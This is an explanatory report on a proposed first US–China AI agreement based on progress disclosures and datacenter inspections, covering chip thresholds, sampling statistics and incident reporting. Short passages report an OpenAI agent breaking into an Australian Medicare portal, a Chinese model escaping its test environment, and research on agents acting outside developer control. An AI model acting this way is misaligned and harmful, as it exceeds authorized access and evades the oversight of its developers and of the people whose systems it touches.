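# A first US–China agreement on AI: mutual transparency and datacenter inspections

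## What is the proposal, and why does it start with datacenters?

A US–China transparency agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposed first deal between the two countries that lead the field. Each government would tell the other how its AI is progressing and let the other inspect the large datacenters where its companies build and run AI systems. At first, the deal would place no limits on AI development. As of December 2026, no such agreement exists, though the two governments have opened a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

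Nick Marsh put the proposal briefly in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a late 2025 guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog. Marsh argued that the US government should immediately start planning for a "narrow, verifiable" deal with China, beginning with "mutual transparency for AI progress and verification on each other's large datacenters". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can handle roughly the range of tasks a person can. Marsh was a visiting fellow at Constellation, an AI safety research center, and the AI Futures Project is a small group that publishes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop.

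The proposal is motivated by fear of a race. Marsh expects the leading country to face three options as AI approaches superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything. It could race ahead and end up handing control to AI systems it has no good reason to trust, sabotage its rival to gain time and risk a war, or make a deal. Marsh thinks a deal is by far the best option, but doubts that either country could sign one tomorrow and be confident that the other was complying. The proposal is therefore for the two countries to learn how to check compliance first and negotiate limits afterwards.

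Marsh makes three claims for this first step:

1. It lays the basis for verifying any later deal that both sides come to want.
2. It does not in itself limit the United States strategically.
3. Delay makes verification significantly harder, because China is building up its own chip industry and because the world keeps adding chips that somebody would have to track down.

Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true. For instance, waiting might well make verification harder even if early inspections teach the inspectors little of use. A deal without caps can still harm a country, since inspectors may learn more at a datacenter than their hosts intended. Marsh describes the deal in only a few sentences and doesn't specify how big a "large" datacenter is, who would inspect it, or what each side would reveal about its progress.

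### Chips, compute and datacenters

Today's AI models learn through training, in which computers run enormous amounts of text, code or images through a model and adjust billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. In inference, the finished model computes a reply to someone's question. Both consist of simple arithmetic repeated on a vast scale, and companies do nearly all of it on AI chips, which are processors built to do many calculations at once. In the field, "compute" means either the capacity of those chips or the amount of calculation a job takes.

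Chips differ a good deal in speed, so counting them can mislead. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. The conversion, described in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, divides a chip's peak operations per second in low-precision, 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's figure. This is only a rough measure of what a site can do, because it leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which also affect how much useful work gets done.

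A datacenter in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, whose chips belong to the Chinese company Huawei, gives a sense of scale. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in its public database, the research group Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, its power at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists about 104,700 Huawei Ascend 910C chips and 7,700 Ascend 910B chips there. On average, each of these roughly 112,000 chips has about 0.7 times the nominal speed of an H100.

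The biggest American sites are far larger. New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and the AI company Anthropic uses, tops Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). It can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego averages about 800. Epoch AI put New Carlisle's compute at 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, a record for a single site at the time. In August 2024, the largest site Epoch AI could find was a Google datacenter in Papillion with 80,000, which is about the size of Horinger today.

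### Why chips and buildings make a better start than algorithms

Building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes chips, data and algorithms, which are the methods developers use to design and train it. An engineer can copy an algorithm without removing the original, or leave the company remembering the gist of it. No inspector could therefore establish that a company has shown all of its algorithms, or that nobody in the country knows a better one. A chip, however, is a physical object that can only be in one place at a time. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a long study by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states might check on each other's AI, bases much of its case on this difference. It argues that compute is easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms because it is a physical asset. It also notes that AI-specialized chips significantly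 outperform other hardware at AI work, so a state that tried to dodge a rule about AI chips by using ordinary computers would be at a serious disadvantage.

Chip production is also concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so investigators can start tracing chips from a small number of factories.

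A large datacenter is also hard to hide, because it needs a great deal of electricity and has to get rid of the heat. Epoch AI studies datacenters without access to the buildings. Its *Methodology* describes how researchers study commercial satellite images, permits and company statements, then use models to estimate power, chips and cost. At Horinger they rely partly on the cooling equipment. The results are useful, but they are estimates. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its figure for the Ascend 910C chips at Horinger by 11 percent, from 118,000 to 104,700.

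People inside a datacenter could do better with simple means. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit datacenters, count the chips and install security cameras to check that declared chips stay in place. This requires physical access but no new technology, so governments could begin immediately. Daniel Kokotajlo, the executive director of the AI Futures Project, made the same point in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026. He said that even a full halt to AI work could be verified today if people went to the datacenters and touched the chips to confirm that they were cold. The drawback of a full halt is that idle chips earn no revenue.

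How much AI compute such visits would cover depends on what counts as a "large" datacenter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that 13 big American sites held about 15 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2025. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent. According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo's side argues that about 99 percent of the relevant compute is in datacenters large enough to declare. If the sites Epoch AI has not yet covered are no bigger on average than those it has, reaching 99 percent would take at least 190 or so sites worldwide. That is a lot of inspections, but not an unreasonable number for two large governments.

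Even a complete count of a country's chips would not answer the most important questions, such as whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers with an old one, and what the government means to do with the model. But it would give a rough bound on how fast the country could advance its AI research. Kokotajlo guessed in an August 2026 Lawfare podcast that ten times more compute would make AI research about three times faster, and a hundred times more would make it ten times faster. If he is right, research speed grows with the square root of compute. An inspector who missed a tenth of a country's chips would then misjudge its speed by only about 5 percent, though missing whole datacenters would matter a good deal more.

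The bound also changes over time. Harack and colleagues plan for two complications. Algorithms may improve quickly, so that the same chips produce much more capable AI, and developers may learn to spread one training run over many distant sites with little loss of efficiency. In the second case, an agreement that covered only large datacenters would miss training done across small ones. Marsh's first step makes most sense while frontier AI still depends on large, conspicuous datacenters.

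### Exchanging, verifying and limiting

People use "AI agreement" for very different commitments, including sharing information, allowing inspectors to verify it, and limiting activity. Suppose China tells the United States how many AI chips its Horinger site holds, and the United States gives China the same figure for New Carlisle. The two have exchanged information, but each must decide whether to believe the other. If American inspectors then count the chips at Horinger and Chinese inspectors count those at New Carlisle, the governments have verified the information. If they also agree that neither site may add chips, or that nobody may train a model above a certain size at either one, they have limited activity, and the inspectors have a rule to enforce.

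Marsh's first step combines information exchange with verification, which Harack and colleagues define as any process by which states can assess whether the others are keeping to an agreement. The part about AI progress is mostly exchange, because progress consists largely of algorithms and unreleased models, and each side could confirm only some of what the other told it. The part about datacenters is verification, but the only promise to check would be that the declarations are true, because there would not yet be a cap to comply with.

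These distinctions matter because each kind is much harder to verify than the last. Harack and colleagues judge that states could verifiably share knowledge of AI risks today, provided that the sender accepts the risk of misuse. States could not yet verify rules about what datacenters may compute, but they probably could after about five years of serious effort, which would include designing and installing special monitoring hardware.

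Marsh's phrase "verification on each other's large datacenters" could mean counting chips and confirming who owns them, in which case the deal would be modest and could start soon. It could also mean establishing what the chips are doing, which would bring the hardest technical problem of the later steps into the first one. The modest reading fits better with Marsh's description of an initial deal that need not be "very intense". It also fits the two suspicions Marsh expects to wreck a later deal, that the other side has hidden chips and that it is using declared chips for forbidden training. A count of declared sites would give investigators a baseline for finding hidden chips, and Marsh proposes preparing separately for forbidden training, with a kit that would restrict existing datacenters to inference.

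### The larger plan

Marsh intended the proposal as a first step. The AI Futures Project sorts possible futures into four plans, and in Marsh's version Plan A is an international agreement, chiefly between the United States and China, to slow the approach to superintelligence. Under Plan B, the US government builds a lead of at least a year without such an agreement, by sabotage if necessary, and then uses that lead to make AI safe. Plan C leaves the race to companies, and the leading ones are somewhat worried about safety and try to gain time to work on it. In Plan D, the leading company isn't worried about safety. Marsh considered Plan A by far the safest of the four and the least likely to happen.

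In July 2026 the group published a full-length account of its preferred plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the two governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The plan is a joint regulatory regime, which goes far beyond a first exchange of visits. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, outlines the terms. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones and move them into datacenters that both sides audit. Developers would have to publish what happens in training datacenters, but customers' use of AI would stay private. If the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy the compute built since it began, so that nobody could resume the race with a bigger stock of chips. The meanings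 of the plan letters have also changed slightly since Marsh's post. Plan C now means slowing down slightly while staying ahead of China, Plan B adds active measures against China's AI, and a new Plan S would shut development down. The group puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the scenario contains only half a deal. The scenario details how governments would see each other's compute and how they could destroy it, but gives no procedure for deciding which uses to forbid. In one episode the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell until they agree on a ban. One of the scenario's authors replied that transparency followed by case-by-case bargaining would still be a significant improvement on the present, and invited better ideas. The objection seems fair, but it weakens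 the case for Marsh's opening move less than the case for Plan A, because two governments can count each other's chips before they have settled who decides what the chips may be used for.

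## What would each side disclose about its AI progress?

Marsh left the content of the progress reports open, but existing laws and outside evaluations suggest six candidates: the compute companies use in large training runs, capability test results, the gap between a company's internal and released models, the share of AI research done by AI, serious incidents, and safety measures. The table shows one way the two governments might report them, with reporting intervals that follow existing rules where there are any. The governments have not negotiated any of this.

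| Item | What a government would report | How often | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in each run above a threshold | Quarterly | Partly, because a chip count sets a ceiling |
| Capability tests | Scores and a description of the test | At each major release and every six months | Yes, for models it can obtain |
| Internal–released gap | Scores of the best internal model and the date its training ended | Quarterly | Almost entirely on trust |
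| AI's share of AI research | Estimated speedup, with a range and the method | Every six months | On trust, unless evaluators work inside the company |
| Serious incidents | What happened, which systems it affected, and the response | Within days of discovery | Partly, if the incident reached its own systems |
| Safety measures | Rules, tests and safeguards in force | Yearly and after major changes | Documents yes, daily practice only through audits |

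### What the other side could check

Training compute is the disclosure most closely tied to datacenter inspections. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents would need about 18 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the size of training run at which California's AI law starts to apply. American inspectors who had counted the chips could therefore conclude that China had hidden at most about 20 such runs there in a year, but they could not tell from the count alone whether it had hidden any.

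A government can check test scores by running the tests itself, if it can get the model. This is easier for the United States, because Chinese developers often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' parameters private. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that British government testers have tested one Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and that it got around the restrictions of their test environment. China could test an American model only after its release, and at best as a customer.

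The tests themselves can be sensitive. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, suggests that the two countries share ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. But he warns that working out how to test for an ability sometimes comes close to working out how to build it. He would share techniques that add far more to safety than to capability. A technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary.

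Descriptions of safety measures are hard to confirm. Sheehan doesn't expect American officials to simply trust Chinese officials who say they are testing for some risk, but he thinks detailed talks often show whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. Washington could learn a good deal about Beijing's competence from such talks, but very little about whether a particular lab had recently skipped a test.

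### What developers already disclose

American developers already report to several authorities, though mostly about safety. The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) summarizes the main laws in a guide. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and every three months send the state's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from AI they use internally. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. From 2028 Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit, but the auditors will check whether a company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

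The European Union's rules start at a tenth of California's compute threshold and require more detailed disclosure. Under the EU's code of practice, before putting a model on the market, a developer sends the European AI Office a report that describes the model's architecture and capabilities and explains why the remaining risks are acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed the code's safety chapter. These American companies have already agreed to give a foreign authority technical details of their models, although the EU is not competing with them to build better ones.

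The US federal government has less formal power. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a voluntary arrangement for giving the government access to models before release. Five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) have agreed to let a federal testing center evaluate their models. The US government would need a new law or the companies' continued cooperation to promise China regular reports.

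Chinese regulators have built a system of mandatory registration and testing over the past four years. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that they can also inspect training data and algorithms. But the binding duties he described apply when a company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. A lab that kept its best model for its own research might therefore owe the regulators much less. An American government would most want to know about such a model. China also has broader guidance in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. The framework warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development might outpace human control. According to Zhao, it recommends that developers validate safety during training but gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to observe.

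Outside evaluators sometimes see more than the public does. The EU code recommends giving them at least 20 business days with a model before release, and possibly access to its written reasoning and to versions with fewer safeguards. But a review before release can come late, because the company may already have used the model internally for months. In June 2026 METR argued that periodic reviews of a whole company are much more promising for assessing misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. This is a good reason to put disclosures between governments on a fixed calendar, with extra reports at major releases.

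### What METR saw at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It is probably the closest thing yet to the progress report Marsh's agreement would need. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much AI contributed to any speedup, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

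METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic gave METR test scores for internal models, figures for training compute and spending on AI agents, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and counts of code changes. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information altogether. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the public version of the assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

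METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident about that.

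METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80 percent of the current speedup to the use of AI, again with wide uncertainty. This matters for Marsh's proposal because inspectors who only counted Anthropic's chips would probably have missed the doubling. Datacenter inspections therefore need to be paired with some report on progress.

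A rival who saw only the released models would also have been misled. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three new models between July and October and had released none of them when METR published. Mowshowitz writes that, with only the public models, one could still argue that progress had jumped once and its underlying pace had not changed. Adding the internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and made that argument untenable.

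AI's share of research is harder to express as a number. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR regarded this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is different from a company's progress. METR had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey in May 2026 for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Counting code has a similar problem. In a discussion of Kwa's LessWrong post about Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output, a reader considered the case where coding takes half of researchers' time and nothing can replace the other half. In that case, even instant coding would at most double their output. If two governments asked for "AI's share of research" without agreeing on a measure,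 the same company could honestly report a twelvefold or a twofold productivity gain.

METR could publish its conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026): the details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive, and publishing them risks "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

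METR's earlier work met far less resistance. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating outside their developers' control. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The companies seem more willing to publish evidence about danger than about what makes their research fast, and a first agreement could take advantage of that.

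Anthropic is unlikely to send Beijing evidence that it would not show the American public. The two governments could still exchange conclusions. An estimate of 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3, is crude, but it would let a government tell a doubling of the pace from a tenfold increase. The government receiving the estimate would have to trust whoever had seen the evidence. Beijing has little reason to rely on a Californian nonprofit that needs Anthropic's permission to enter, and Chinese rules give outside evaluators no continuing role inside a lab. Chinese evaluators could read the unredacted evidence at Anthropic's offices, but they would return home knowing the company's roadmap.

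Reports written by the companies alone would be weaker still. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Yet the report was unusually open. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited Anthropic with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have withheld.

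### Total research transparency

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the ideal would be "total research transparency", which she sees as the core of the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Anyone could see what an AI researcher can see, such as training code and model designs, and run any experiment a researcher can run. Developers would still protect customer data and the models' parameters.

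Cotra's case draws on the Frontier Risk Report. Each question METR asked the companies needed an obvious connection to misalignment, so METR had to plan its argument about risk before it saw the evidence. It could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. A friend of Cotra's compared this to auditing a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

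With total transparency, outsiders could find dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. Enforcement would also be much simpler, because once governments agreed that a training method was too risky, anyone could check whether a company was using it. Researchers at competing companies would have the expertise and the motive to do so. Cotra adds that companies would find it much harder to build secret loyalties into AI systems that governments and armies may depend on.

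She acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and that the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China. She expects governments will most likely have to settle for a more limited system that relies on outside auditors.

The worry that disclosure speeds up the other side matters more in Marsh's first step than in Plan A, because Plan A's joint controls would stop a lab from freely exploiting a rival's method. Without those controls, Chinese developers could adopt an American method the same week they learned of it, and the country with more good methods would lose more by disclosing them. Total transparency in the first step would also contradict Marsh's claim that the deal does not limit the United States strategically.

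Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing and safeguards will assume it has abandoned safety to win the race. Governments could reduce that fear by exchanging safety rules, test results and rough estimates of how fast their AI is advancing, without revealing training methods.

### What an incident report would need

Each country should report incidents faster than anything else on the list, because the other country may be the victim. The United States has proposed a notification mechanism for certain AI-related national security incidents. It would need a threshold for which events count, a reporting deadline, and agreement on what a notification must contain. A breach in Australia shows how much can go wrong without these rules.

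Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages released in parliament. Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, while researching medical spending. It retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review that covered billions of test and training runs. On September 10 the company emailed a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

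A threshold based on damage could easily have missed this case. California's list of reportable incidents centers on death, injury, catastrophic harm and models that deceptively subvert their developers' controls. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had read patient records. But between the United States and China, even a harmless break-in could be dangerous, because Chinese officials who found an American company's agent in a government server might well mistake it for an American intelligence operation. A better threshold would depend on the agent's conduct. The governments could report whenever an AI agent gains unauthorized access to a system in the other country or escapes its developer's control, even if it does no harm. They couldn't set the threshold much lower, because companies run agents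 so often that reports of every minor lapse would soon fill the channel with trivia.

Existing laws offer several models for the reporting deadline. New York and Illinois will require reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, the EU code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and California generally allows 15. OpenAI took 29 days, so it would have missed all of these deadlines if the clock had started on August 12. None of them would have shortened the 54 days between the breach and August 12, so an agreement should also require developers to review their agents' activity regularly.

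OpenAI attributed the delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Governments could deal with this by asking for a short notice first and the full account later. The EU code already requires updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. On September 16 OpenAI published six other incidents under a new reporting framework, which puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for publication, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. Delaying publication can protect a victim who has not yet fixed the flaw, but it does not justify delaying notice to the victim.

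A report between Washington and Beijing would also have to pass from the company to its own government, and then to the other government. Each government would need a named office staffed around the clock. Services Australia checked its mailbox once a day, and the mailbox tended to attract hoaxes.

The content of OpenAI's email was better than its timing. The company explained that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It described what the model had read and written, said it had found no evidence of deleted data or continuing access, and offered a briefing. A rival government would also want to know when the intrusion began and ended, whether anyone had ordered it, and whether the agent was still running. Technical details need more care, because a description that helps the victim repair a flaw can also help an attacker. If an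 American agent broke into another Australian system, Washington should give Canberra the details and Beijing only a general account.

China could check a report about its own systems against its server logs, but these might not reveal a breach, since Australia's government had failed to detect the one there. If an agent escaped control inside an American lab and never touched a Chinese system, China would have no logs to check. It would have to rely on the US government's account, which would be based largely on the company's. Employees might be the best check on both the government and the company, and California already protects those who report violations of its AI law to the authorities.

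## How would inspectors check a declared datacenter?

A declared datacenter is easier to check than an incident inside a foreign lab, because inspectors can visit the building and count the chips. Researchers have already planned most of the procedure for such a visit, largely by borrowing from nuclear and chemical arms control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains the most detailed plan, in the form of a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the race to superintelligence. Their treaty goes much further than Marsh's proposal by banning large training runs, but the two governments could adopt its rules for declaring and inspecting chips without the ban.

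### Which datacenters count as large?

The governments could set the threshold for declaration by computing capacity or by electrical power. Scher and colleagues use capacity, and propose that each country eventually declare every group of connected chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents because of their training ban. At half its peak 8-bit speed, a cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, above which a training run would need approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, above which training would be forbidden. Breaking the ban with a cluster just under the threshold would therefore be impractical. Marsh's first step doesn't include a training ban, so it can begin with much larger sites. Scher and colleagues would also begin with large sites, covering clusters above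 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, focuses on clusters with thousands of high-end chips. It adds that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be practical, since frontier developers were already working near that scale in early 2025. An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, mentions a threshold based on power, possibly 1 megawatt. The table compares the two kinds of threshold, using the MIRI report's figure of about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s.

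| Threshold in H100-equivalents | Power, if the chips are H100s | Could the other side find such sites from outside? | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Yes, easily | The largest sites, but not Horinger |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Probably | Some of the roughly 500 datacenters of all kinds above 10 MW (2023 estimate) |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Unclear | Some of the thousands or tens of thousands of datacenters above 1 MW (2023 estimate) |
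| 16 | 0.02 MW | Hardly ever | Also small clusters at startups and research groups |

The 2023 estimates are old and include datacenters of every kind. AI accounted for less than a fifth of datacenter power in 2024, so a threshold based on power alone would send inspectors to many buildings without AI chips.

Recent data better show how compute is divided among sites. Epoch AI's 86 listed sites hold about 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Reaching 99 percent would take about 190 sites in total if the others were as big on average, about 300 if they were half as big, and nearly 1,200 if they were a tenth as big. Scher and colleagues expect a small number of sites to hold most of the chips, based on a distribution they fitted to 2025 data.

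The choice of unit can decide whether a site must be declared. China would have to declare Horinger under a threshold of 100,000 chips or 130 megawatts, but not under one of 100,000 H100-equivalents, because the site's 112,000 chips are slower than H100s. Huawei's chips do less work per unit of electricity than an H100, so Beijing might object to a power threshold, which would make China declare sites with less compute than the American sites it covers.

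The other side can estimate a site's power from outside, which is a great advantage of a power threshold. But chips do about 1.6 times more work per watt each year, according to the earlier MIRI report. After four years, a site just under a fixed power threshold could have more than six times as much compute as when the threshold was set. Capacity thresholds also become outdated, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. The governments would have to review either kind of threshold every year or so.

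A sensible first threshold would be 10,000 H100-equivalents or 10 megawatts of AI equipment, whichever a site reaches first. It would easily cover Horinger, and each country would have a fair chance of detecting the other's undeclared sites from outside. A country could still stay below the threshold by dividing its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 100,000 chips spread over 20 sites of 5,000. Even if training across them cost 30 percent more, a determined government could easily afford it. The agreement should therefore count linked sites as one. Scher and colleagues treat chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, if their machines are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same job.

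### Declarations and building plans

Each country would then give the other a register of its large sites. Under the draft treaty, the register lists the location, type and number of the chips, any serial numbers, and how the chips are connected. It is due 120 days after the treaty takes effect, and each country must update it at least every 90 days. A country must also give 14 days' notice before it moves chips. Broken chips stay on the register until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. Without that rule, a country could write off working chips as broken and send them to a secret site.

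Baker and colleagues distinguish between declaring who owns chips and declaring what the chips do. Declarations of what the chips do would contain models, training data and code, a developer's most valuable secrets. Marsh's first step requires only declarations of ownership. A list of datacenters could also serve as a list of military targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

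Before inspectors count anything, they need to know that they are seeing the whole site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has a procedure for this called design information verification. A state gives the agency drawings and a description of a facility, and inspectors compare them with the actual building. They check again when the operator changes something.

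For a datacenter, the drawings would show the halls, the racks (the tall cabinets that hold the chips), the power supply, the backup generators, the cooling equipment and the loading docks. Inspectors would walk through the building with the drawings, measure the halls and follow the main cables and cooling pipes. If a thick power cable ran through a wall and the drawings showed no room behind it, they would ask to see the other side. The comparison would probably take longest on the first visit, because inspectors could later concentrate on what had changed.

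Governments could make new datacenters easier to inspect. The IAEA already advises builders on designing nuclear facilities that are easy to inspect. Scher and colleagues would like countries to keep AI chips apart from ordinary computers, though they concede that mixed datacenters are common and that separating the machines might not be worth the trouble.

### Counting and identifying the chips

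*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists what inspectors might examine in a datacenter. They would compare the chips' identification numbers with the declared inventory, add up the site's total computing power and look for signs of tampering. The paper also mentions logs of chip activity, but a first agreement that only counts chips could leave those out.

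Inspectors can easily count racks by walking down the aisles, but checking what is inside the racks takes longer. The operator could produce a list of serial numbers from its own network in seconds, but it could also falsify the list, because it controls the software that produces it. Inspectors therefore have to open the racks themselves, and at a large site they can only do this for a random sample.

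Suppose a site declares 1,000 racks of 72 chips, or 72,000 chips in all. Some racks are not as declared. They might be empty, for example, because the owner has moved the chips to a secret site. The inspectors pick racks at random and examine every chip in each rack they pick. The probability that they find at least one false rack is

P = 1 − C(N−b, n) / C(N, n)

Here N is the number of declared racks, b is the number that are falsely declared, and n is the number the inspectors check. C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n racks out of N, and C(N−b, n) is the number of ways to choose n correctly declared racks. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the inspectors happen to choose only correctly declared racks. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that they find at least one falsely declared rack.

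| False racks | Chips in them | Racks checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5,040 | 60 | 99% |
| 50 | 3,600 | 60 | 96% |
| 10 | 720 | 60 | 46% |
| 10 | 720 | 260 | 95% |
| 1 | 72 | 950 | 95% |

Checking 60 racks is enough to catch fairly large frauds. To equip a secret site with 5,000 chips from this datacenter, an owner would have to empty about 70 racks, and the inspectors would almost certainly notice. Small frauds take much more work to find. If a team needs ten minutes per rack, 60 racks take ten hours and 260 take more than 43. The governments should therefore decide in advance how many missing chips would matter. In a datacenter of 72,000 chips, spending most of a week looking for 720 missing ones hardly seems worthwhile.

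The formula assumes that the host can't predict the sample, so inspectors should draw the rack numbers on the spot, and nobody should move equipment until they have finished. They also have to check whole racks. If the owner had taken four chips out of every rack, an inspector who looked at one chip in each might easily miss the removal, but one who counted every chip would find 68 instead of 72 in the first rack.

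The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every false rack they check. If they miss one in five, the chance of catching at least one of 50 false racks with a sample of 60 falls from 96 percent to a little over 90 percent. Such mistakes are plausible because a host can copy a serial number onto a weaker or broken chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that basic serial numbers would not stop a determined cheat. It favors chips that can be identified by a secret digital key or by tiny physical differences that are hard to copy. Many AI chips already have some such feature, but nobody can yet be sure that it would withstand a government with physical access to the chip. Until then, inspectors could disconnect a few racks from the network and time them on a standard calculation, a test that a rack full of dummies would fail.

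### Checking the count against power and cooling

Inspectors can also estimate the number of chips from the electricity supply, without relying on labels. An H100 uses 700 watts, or about 1.3 kilowatts including the rest of the server, based on the MIRI figure of 130 megawatts for 100,000 chips. If the chips in the example were H100s, a rack of 72 would draw about 94 kilowatts at full load and the 1,000 racks about 94 megawatts. The building would need somewhat more for cooling. At a real site, inspectors would use the manufacturer's figure for the declared chip model.

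Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the cooling system must also be able to remove about 94 megawatts. Inspectors can work out its capacity from the equipment. If a site declared 1,000 racks but had power and cooling for 2,000, the owner might be planning to expand, or the site might have another hall that is not on the plans.

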